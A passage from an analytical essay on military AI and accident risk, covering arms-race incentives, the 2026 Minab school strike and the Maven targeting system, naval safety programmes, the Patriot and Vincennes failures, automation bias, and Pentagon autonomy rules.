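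Defeat harms the country that decides when to field a weapon, but that country's accidents often harm foreigners. A defence ministry that counts only its own country's losses will use too low a value for *H*, and will field weapons earlier than it would if it counted everyone's.

### How a race changes the calculation

The estimate of *d* depends on what the rival does. A year of testing is dangerous if the rival fields its own system in the meantime, and much less so if the rival is testing too. Take two evenly matched countries, A and B, that both face the figures above. If one fields early while the other tests, the first gains the 2 billion dollar advantage and the second loses the same amount. Fielding early also costs each country that does it an expected 200 million dollars in accidents. The outcomes, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

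| | B tests | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1.8 |
| **A fields early** | A: +1.8, B: −2 | A: −0.2, B: −0.2 |

A does better by fielding early whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both rush. Although each government has applied the inequality correctly, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each ends up 200 million dollars worse off than if both had tested. If one side's accident can also damage the other, or start a war between them, both lose more than the table shows.

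In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology at CNAS, made this argument without the arithmetic. He denied that the competition in military AI was an arms race in the scholarly sense, but warned that believing in a race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. Hegseth's memorandum fits this prediction quite well, since it calls the competition a race and gives that as a reason to remove obstacles to fielding. But the memorandum is evidence only about the American side. It does not show whether China's armed forces are cutting their tests for the same reason, even though Hegseth asserts that America's potential adversaries are running a "wartime arms race".

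Hegseth can reply that a country that tests alone gets the worst result in the table. That is true, and it makes the racing argument a better reason for rivals to slow down together than for one to slow down alone. But the table assumes that the two start level, and Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that the United States already has a lead. A country that is a year ahead can spend a month on tests and still be eleven months ahead. The lead may be shorter, or may shrink quickly, as Danzig believes. Even so, a leader has more time to test than a pursuer, and it is odd to cite the lead as a strength and then ignore it when arguing against tests.

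### The strike on the school in Minab

Seven weeks after Hegseth signed the memorandum, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On the first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a southern Iranian city of about 80,000 people. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other counts differ a little, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that at least 123 children died.

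According to every account from inside the American investigation, the strike's planners thought they were attacking a naval base. It was an accident, though that does not make it blameless. The missiles apparently worked, and the error was in the analysis.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials and others who spoke anonymously, chiefly to Bloomberg. Several newspapers carry Bloomberg's reporting, so the same claim in three papers may rest on the same few people. Those closest to the investigation have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they choose what to pass on and may want to blame the software, the intelligence agencies or Hegseth.

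The public evidence is more limited, but it establishes fairly well that the United States fired the missiles. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command (Centcom) ran the attack on Iran, linked the explosion to an American strike in testimony to the House of Representatives in May, according to ABC Color. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the bombing to the United States and concluded that it could amount to a war crime. The mission also found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to establish what happened.

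The chain of errors began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military and politics. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch with play markings. Anyone could have bought these images, so this part of the account does not depend on anonymous sources.

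People familiar with the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached a commander. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times reported separately that an analyst had recognised the building as a probable school and told one other person, and that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

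The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised its "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system, MARS, but is years behind schedule. Minab was not an isolated case. In the mid-2010s some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated entries on the country, and the most important ones took more than a year.

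The next events in the chain took place in the last days of February. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to settle the list of targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The school, which the database still listed as one of its facilities, was entered into the Maven Smart System with the other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day.

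Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders manage an operation from targeting onwards. Staff in earlier wars needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The officials said some people at Centcom expected it to warn them of stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why they expected this. Relying on a machine for a check it does not perform resembles automation bias, which experimenters have also produced in the laboratory.

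Palantir's spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that nothing points to a fault in its software, and that supplying the data and spotting weaknesses in the intelligence are not the company's job. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. This may be a good defence of Palantir, but it is a poor defence of the arrangement as a whole. If the supplier leaves checking to the users and the users rely on the software for it, the arrangement fails because nobody checks, even if each describes its own part correctly.

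The error could also have been caught by the military's civilian-harm teams, which map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. The Biden administration had built up this work after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth then dismantled most of it. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that he had cut a number of teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Centcom's own team from ten to one. According to an impeachment resolution against Hegseth, described in Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026), the cut at combatant commands such as Centcom was more than 90 per cent, but a charge by political opponents is not independent proof. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but not compulsory,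 and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

Commanders can also order target vetting, a further check in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a building is. American doctrine makes it optional, but one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom reportedly did vet targets before the attack. Either this target was not vetted, or officials vetted it and approved it even though it was a school with a painted playground.

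### Which failures came from haste

Haste did not cause the wrong entry in the database, which survived for about seven years and several reviews when nobody was rushing to attack Minab. If anything, slowness was to blame, because a replacement for MIDB that arrived on time might have connected the analyst's remark to the target list. In his January speech, Hegseth complained that too much of the department's data sits in separate databases where the people who need it cannot see it, which fairly describes what happened to the 2019 remark. In the memorandum, he had ordered every part of the department to list and share its data. This is the best support the Minab case gives to his view, though a shared remark is useful only if somebody reads it, and the later reviewers had looked at the building itself.

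Haste mattered at the end of the chain, where compressed planning and a thousand targets in a day left no time to find an old mistake. In the earlier formula for expected losses from accidents, a faster campaign raises the number of exposures per day, and less checking raises the error rate per exposure. Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a force that strikes 1,000 targets should expect one strike like the one on the school.

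The reliance on Maven is harder to classify. The Pentagon had made the system central to its operations within about a year, the kind of rapid adoption Hegseth wants everywhere. But the anonymous accounts do not establish that a slower introduction would have corrected the users' expectations. An evaluator could have run a simple test by adding some buildings with known changes of use to a practice list and watching whether anyone at Centcom noticed. An official in a hurry might consider such a test a blocker, but it would have taken only days.

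The staff cuts were a policy choice, not a result of the February deadline, but they made the deadline harder to meet safely. If a basic check for signs of civilian use takes half an hour per target, a thousand targets need 500 hours of work. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in five days, while one person would need fifty. The half hour is a guess, but one person would take ten times as long as ten people however long each check takes.

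Fielding a system quickly is different from operating quickly, and the memorandum is mainly about fielding. A military could adopt Maven quickly and still use the hours it saves to examine each target more carefully. At Minab, by the officials' account, planners used the time saved to strike more targets sooner. The United States chose the day of its attack and was not responding to a surprise attack that left no time for checking. Removing one doubtful building from the first day's list would have added almost nothing to the chance of defeat, so *d* × *W* for that decision was close to zero, and even a small chance of killing 120 children should have outweighed it. The general claim that defeat is worse than an accident may be true without justifying the strike, because a single check very rarely determines whether a country is defeated.

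The calculation for a whole system can give a different result. American transport regulators value each death that a safety rule prevents at roughly 13 million dollars. If a planner applied that figure to the deaths at Minab, the accident would cost about 2 billion dollars, well below the 10 billion needed to reverse the decision in the earlier example. On those invented figures, a government would still field the system early and accept some chance of an accident like Minab. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust such calculations, and it is at least a reason to look for inexpensive checks before relying on a calculation for the whole system.

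The Minab strike also gives mixed evidence on whether militaries learn from using systems in the field. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. This is the kind of learning that Hegseth describes, and it came quickly. But organisations benefit from experience only while they retain its lessons, and the civilian-harm teams that the Pentagon created in response to the Kabul strike of 2021 were mostly gone by the time they were needed.

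Others can hardly learn from an inquiry they cannot read. Cooper ordered the investigation into the Iran school strike in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. One person familiar with it said the general submitted the result in April. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was still going on, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

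The elections have passed, and on 27 November ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but that would not help much while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is incomplete.

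## The view that design, discipline and human supervision can control accidents

Danzig and Hegseth both expect accidents but disagree about how much a country should give up to avoid them. Others think armed forces can make accidents rare, because parts of some armed forces already have. They would say that Minab was not inevitable, since a link between two databases or one more review might have saved the school. The main theoretical objection comes from Perrow, who thought that no amount of good management could prevent accidents in certain systems.

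### Perrow's dilemma

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that complex systems and tightly coupled systems need opposite kinds of management. Complex systems fail in ways nobody planned for, so the operators nearest the fault need the freedom to investigate and improvise. Tightly coupled systems leave no time for that, and one operator's improvisation may disrupt a distant part of the plant, so managers have to set the response in advance and enforce it. A system with both properties needs local discretion and central control at the same time. Perrow did not believe an organisation could provide both, and he wanted societies to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

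Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the argument on American nuclear command in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case seemed unlikely to support Perrow, because the nuclear forces had money, strict discipline and every reason to be careful, and had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan still found a long series of near misses, including false warnings of attack. In some cases, a safety measure had created the danger.

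One such measure was a bomber that the US Air Force kept in the air near its missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether a Soviet attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. In January 1968 the B-52 flying this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have cut off contact with the radar and the bomber together, which is what headquarters would have expected in a Soviet attack.

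Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better than more optimistic theories, and that the United States had been lucky as well as careful. But the near misses also suggest, as does the bomber crash in North Carolina, that some of the safeguards worked.

As with Danzig's forecast, how often accidents happen matters more than whether they are inevitable. An accident that happens on average once in 50 years has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in any 50-year period. If better management reduces the average to once in 5,000 years, the chance falls to 1 per cent, an improvement most governments would welcome. The practical disagreement is about how far an organisation can reduce the rate.

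### Aircraft carriers

In the 1980s the Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts went to sea on American aircraft carriers to find out why so few accidents happened there. A carrier's deck is crowded with fuel, bombs and running engines, and many of its crew are barely out of school. The researchers found that the crew mostly followed rank in the daily routine, but when aircraft were landing, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing without asking anyone.

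This is a direct answer to Perrow, since the crew uses central control at some times and local discretion at others, and rehearses switching between them. The approach also depends on people admitting mistakes. In a story that high-reliability researchers often repeat, a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land ashore while the crew searched, and the next day his superiors commended him in a formal ceremony.

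Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in *Machine Failing* that the researchers often studied operations, such as non-combat flying, in which safety did not have to compete with other goals. The Vietnam War was a harsher test. By July 1967, crews on the USS *Forrestal* routinely connected rockets to their firing circuits early to launch aircraft faster. That month, an electrical surge fired a rocket across the deck into a parked aircraft, and the fire killed 134 men. Fires on two other carriers, the *Oriskany* in 1966 and the *Enterprise* in 1969, killed another 72.

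The Navy responded with better firefighting training and bombs that could survive longer in a fire, so the Berkeley researchers were observing people who worked under rules that came out of those disasters. High reliability is possible, but the Navy learned how to achieve it through disasters. Local discretion also contributed to the *Forrestal* fire.

### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies much less on discretion. It began after the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a joint in a seawater pipe had probably failed, and that the spray had shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

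Under SUBSAFE, the Navy certifies everything that keeps the sea out of a submarine or helps it recover from flooding. Builders must supply "objective quality evidence", meaning records of materials, welds and tests that someone else can verify. A valve without these records is not certified, even if it looks sound. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot overrule the engineers responsible for technical standards, and separate safety staff audit both.

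Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost none with full SUBSAFE certification and only one without it, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard.

Sixty years without a loss is impressive, though it doesn't establish exactly how much the loss rate fell. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could be as high as one loss every 20 years. Some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, since the Navy had already cut its losses to about one every six years between the end of the Second World War and the *Thresher*. Even so, a fall from one loss every six years to one every 20 would be a reduction of more than two-thirds. The Soviet and Russian navies also had modern nuclear submarines but lost several in the same period, including the *Komsomolets* in 1989 and the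 *Kursk* in 2000, so newer boats alone don't explain the improvement well.

SUBSAFE succeeds partly because its scope is narrow. Water pressure at a given depth is constant and, unlike an adversary, does not adapt. In February 2001 the USS *Greeneville* demonstrated an emergency surfacing for civilian guests off Hawaii, using the kind of system that had failed on the *Thresher*. The system worked as designed, but the submarine came up underneath the *Ehime Maru*, a Japanese training ship for fishery students, and nine people on the ship died. SUBSAFE certifies the submarine's own systems, so it did not cover the risk of hitting another ship.

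### How armed forces buy software

Ding thinks that both Perrow's followers and the high-reliability school begin their analysis too late, after a military has put its equipment into service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made while engineers were still developing the concept. A crew may have little power to make software safe by the time they receive it.

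He blames the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor receives a list of requirements, then designs, writes and tests the software in that order, and lets users try it near the end. Users may then find the controls confusing or use the software in ways the programmers never imagined. By the time they report a hazard, the contractor may have built so much on the faulty idea that nobody wants to pay to change it.

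To test this, Ding chose three accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories: the 1988 shootdown of an airliner by the USS *Vincennes*, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of a British and an American aircraft, and the 2017 *McCain* collision. He looked for evidence that only his theory would predict, such as a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have fixed. He supplemented the official inquiries with declassified documents, archived discussions among computer-safety specialists, and interviews with contractors and officials, because the officers who staff the inquiries tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials. The official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

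About an hour before the *McCain* collision, the captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode. In that mode, sailors at different stations could take control of the ship, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. Sailors had complained that they could not interpret the warnings on the crowded display, and they often disabled the touch screen because an accidental touch could move the rudder. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in how people use equipment. When it later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

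Much of the case also fits the other theories. The crew was exhausted and poorly trained, as high-reliability researchers would expect. But the captain preferred the backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. High-reliability researchers usually praise experienced people who work around the rules. Ding's case shows that whether a workaround helps depends on how well the operator understands the machine.

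His fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force planned the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul with software from its own software unit, Kessel Run. The unit's programmers worked in short cycles with constant feedback from users, and when the number of flights overloaded the program, they fixed it within 12 hours.

Ding's evidence explains particular accidents better than it shows how much the waterfall method matters in general. If 95 per cent of military software came from waterfall projects, three accidents chosen at random would all involve waterfall software 86 per cent of the time, even if the method had no effect on safety. Ding acknowledges that Kabul is only one operation. A failure there might have sent a plane to the wrong airport but would not have fired a missile. He also doubts that constant revision is the right way to build software for nuclear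 command.

His account does show a gap in rules that focus on code. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reviewers may catch bugs this way, but they would not have caught the trouble on the *McCain*, where much of the software worked as designed.

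### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery stationed there to intercept such missiles did not fire. Strictly speaking, this was a failure rather than an accident, since Iraq intended the harm, but it shows how a tiny design error can grow.

After a Patriot radar detected a possible missile, its computer predicted where a Scud would be a moment later, and the radar searched a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the radar found nothing there, the computer treated the first detection as a false alarm. The prediction depended on an accurate time.

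The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless repeating fraction, just as one third is in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to store it. It cut off the rest, which made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the clock error was

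3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its 1992 report on the failure, calculated how far this moved the range gate.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last row implies a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second. At about 1,680 metres per second, another common figure for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the GAO estimated that the radar would start missing its target after about 20 hours.

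Robert Skeel, a mathematician, explained in 1992 that an incomplete software improvement had made an old rounding error in the Patriot's timekeeping dangerous. The Patriot predicted a missile's position using the interval between two times, so the errors would nearly cancel if both times were wrong by the same amount. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the system track fast missiles, but had used it in only some parts of the program. The computer was therefore subtracting a slightly wrong time from a nearly correct one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

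Ding argues that this accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, because specialists understood the cause and had already written a correction. His claim that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it is harder to accept. Contractors made the software error, but high-reliability organisations are good at passing on warnings in usable form. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks before the attack. On 21 February the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer took about a minute and reset the drift to zero, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift below about 55 metres. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

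Correct software might not have saved the soldiers either. In another report, the GAO found strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in only about 9 per cent of the war's engagements.

### What the crew of the *Vincennes* believed

Armed forces also rely on people to catch machines' errors. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. When the captain fired, the airliner was at roughly 12,000 feet and still climbing, while the crew were reporting it below 8,000 feet. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

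The *Vincennes* is a poor example of machine failure or of a crew trusting a machine too much. The official investigation blamed mainly human error under stress. It suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. Later writers put more weight on the amount of information and the awkward displays.

Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings from different times, in his head or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, told Ding that he had ended up screaming at his boss over the need for a rate-of-change indicator. RCA sent the Navy a specification, and the Navy responded with a single meeting of a few hours. The GAO also criticized the Aegis tests, reporting that crews could work out roughly when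 a mock attack would come and from where. Hindsight cannot explain this criticism, because the GAO had finished its interviews about the testing before the shootdown.

There may have been another cause. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and it apparently changed the airliner's number when it merged the ship's data with data from the nearby frigate USS *Sides*. The old number then went to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen data for the American aircraft, which was descending. Perrow's followers can fairly call this an unexpected interaction. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger of changing a number automatically, and that the system should at least have alerted the operator.

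On either account, putting a person in charge did not provide an independent check. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, and the screen showed its correct altitude throughout.

### Experiments on automation bias

The opposite mistake is automation bias, which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured by giving students a simulated flying task. All the students had to watch several gauges, which were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid had the same gauges but looked at them less carefully.

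Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the question in a more military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment published in 2024. They recruited 9,000 adults, in representative samples from nine countries, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants made a first judgement, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, with varying descriptions of how well that source had been tested. Everyone could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn had registered their predictions in advance, so they could not adjust the theory to fit the results.

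They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and the description of the aid also affected their willingness to switch.

The participants were ordinary adults answering a survey with no lives at stake, so the results may not apply to a trained crew. If they do, a short introductory course in AI could be worse than none, because it might make wary soldiers overconfident. Training would have to be thorough enough to teach them when a particular system fails.

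Telling supervisors to be sceptical of a computer is not enough, because they may also overrule its correct answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer classifies 1,000 aircraft and gets 10 wrong. Its supervisors correct 5 of those errors but also overrule 1 per cent of the 990 correct answers, which adds about 10 new errors. Supervision therefore raises the number of mislabelled aircraft from 10 to about 15. In this example, it helps only if supervisors overrule fewer than about 1 in 200 correct answers.

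Counting every mistake equally is too simple, because a crew that wrongly holds fire may lose only a little time, while one that wrongly fires may destroy an airliner. Outside a real attack, a rule that lets people veto a shot but never start one is therefore safer than the total number of mistakes implies, but during an attack, a crew that holds fire may lose its ship.

### Can the wider process catch the error?

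In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) argued that critics look at the weapon alone and ignore the larger process by which armed forces decide to use force, in which a single operator is only one of many checks. Because of this process, he judged that the commonly feared dangers of military AI pose little real risk of civilian deaths or friendly fire. But he worried that a military could concentrate on building a capability and neglect the testing, training and institutions it needs, and that AI could make targeting decisions harder to understand.

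Each review step, like a person in the loop, helps most when it draws on separate information. If 1,000 mistaken targets go through three independent reviews, each of which catches 90 per cent of the mistakes it sees, only about one gets through. But if 200 of the mistakes come from a database that all three reviewers trust, and none of them notices anything odd, about 201 get through. A fourth review that uses the same database would catch almost none of them, while one person with a recent photograph might catch most of the 200.

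Minab, where a wrong database entry went uncorrected through several reviews, looks much more like the second case. Lewis could reply that the American process normally includes better checks, some of which officials had cut or skipped. But then the low risk depends on commanders keeping the process intact when they are in a hurry.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text describes a coming shift from systems in which a person initiates an action to ones in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. It says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's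 AI did not select or strike targets by itself. The official may be describing current practice accurately, but Lewis's argument holds only if that practice continues.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main American rule on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person in the loop.

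The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and training and procedures for each system. Operators must be able to understand the controls, a rule that might have helped on the *Vincennes*. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. When the department announced the directive, it said the purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive is therefore mainly a policy for preventing accidents, although much of the public debate about it concerns ethics.

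The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment, which is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither the 2012 original nor the 2023 update made clear what level was appropriate or who would decide. The American government has called the term flexible, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). There is a case for flexibility, because a ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, too little time for a person to approve each shot. But a flexible standard gives engineers less to test against than the rules of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which let an inspector reject a particular weld.

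The Congressional Research Service also lists exclusions from the directive, including cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software like Maven, which recommends targets for people to attack with ordinary missiles, seems to fall largely outside it, so the directive could work as intended without preventing another incident like the one in Minab.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, noted in *NOTEWORTHY* that the 2023 revision was the first major one since 2012. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. In it, President Trump called for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are reliable and controllable. The deadline passed in September, and no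 news outlet appears to have reported a new text. One may still exist, since the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine quietly. The January 2023 version is the latest available to the public.

Congress may write part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the requirement for appropriate human judgment into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, though it does not define appropriate human judgment. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive the directive's tests today, but not once they were law.

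Rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, as separate Pentagon guidelines from 2021 encourage. The office that helps to teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But SUBSAFE's record comes from decades of inspections by people with the authority to refuse a submarine, and three staff members cannot do anything similar for 300 projects.

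### What one owner can fix alone

A navy can inspect its own pipes, redesign its steering controls and restart its computers. It can also find some of the effects that appear only when its systems interact by testing them together. For example, two American ships could have exchanged radar data in an exercise until a track number changed, and the Navy could then have corrected the software before anyone was in danger. In accidents of this kind, the owner has access to every relevant part, and the main obstacles to prevention are a lack of money, time and willingness to listen to users.

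A military can do less to prevent an accident that also depends on someone else's equipment. The *Vincennes* and the *Sides* sent the Iranian airliner repeated warnings, but most went out on a military distress frequency that it could not receive. The US Navy did not need Iran's cooperation to put civilian radios on its ships and teach crews to follow civilian air traffic. But to keep airliners away from a battle, it would have needed Iranian controllers to know where the fighting was and warn pilots.

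Ukraine could likewise program a drone to come down in an empty area when its position from satellite navigation does not match its own estimate of how far it has flown. That might prevent some stray drones from reaching Estonia. But Ukrainian engineers cannot test the drone against transmitters that Russia has not yet switched on, and Russia has no reason to help them.

Allies are easier to ask for cooperation than rivals, but they still have to work together to prevent accidents. However well trained, an air-defence crew can't recognise a friendly aircraft by a code that the aircraft's owner has not shared.

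## The view that accidents do not start wars

Sceptics accept that military accidents kill people, but they think governments go to war for other reasons. They put *f*, the chance that a government retaliates for an accident, close to zero.

### Blainey's case that leaders choose war

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey examined three centuries of wars for *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973. He concluded that no wars are "unintended or 'accidental'". Lehmann quotes this judgement with approval in *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition. In Blainey's view, leaders often do not intend the length of the war, its bloodiness, or their own defeat.

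Blainey's explanation depends on how two governments in a dispute estimate their relative power. If they agree about who would win, the weaker one gives way. If each expects to win, neither will concede, and they fight to find out who is stronger. According to a review of his book published by the Hoover Institution, he derided "miscalculation" as a cause of war. At least one side has miscalculated before every war, so miscalculation cannot explain why some disputes end in fighting and others do not. Accidents have little place in this theory, since a collision between two patrol boats hardly changes which country is stronger.

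In a 1984 essay, the British military historian Michael Howard agreed that leaders choose war but put more weight on fear. In his view, they see a rival growing stronger and decide to fight while they still can. He thought at least half of these leaders got a result they did not expect. Even so, he had yet to find an accidental war, by which he meant one that began by mistake and continued with no political purpose.

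An accident can still serve as an excuse for war. *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) applies Blainey's argument to Taiwan and concludes that if China went to war after a military mishap, it would be because Beijing had already decided that the time was right. A government or army can also stage an incident to create an excuse. In September 1931, without authorisation from Tokyo, Japanese officers in Manchuria set off a bomb beside a railway, blamed the Chinese and seized the city of Mukden. Blainey counts this as a rare modern case of soldiers starting a war on their own, but the officers acted deliberately.

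Pottinger and Turpin also think that worrying about accidental war can be harmful. If Washington might cut back its patrols for fear of a collision, Chinese pilots have a reason to fly dangerously close to American aircraft. The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that Beijing reasons this way. Pottinger and Turpin infer it mainly from China's behaviour and from how rarely Chinese officials mention accidental war.

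The larger problem is that the sceptics' claim is partly true by definition. Howard wrote that starting a war is "almost by definition" a deliberate act. Suppose a president sees a false report of 200 incoming missiles and orders a launch in response. The order is deliberate, so the war would not count as accidental, even though a working computer would have prevented it. Blainey's theory also fits this case badly, because a president who fires on a false warning is not optimistic about winning. Even if somebody always decides to fight, as Blainey argues, an accident could change that decision.

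### What 1914 shows about accidental war

The First World War is the standard example of an accidental war. The political scientist Quackenbush (2023) objects that modern research points to deliberate choices, although theorists of deterrence and bargaining still build on the idea that a crisis can become a war that nobody decided to fight.

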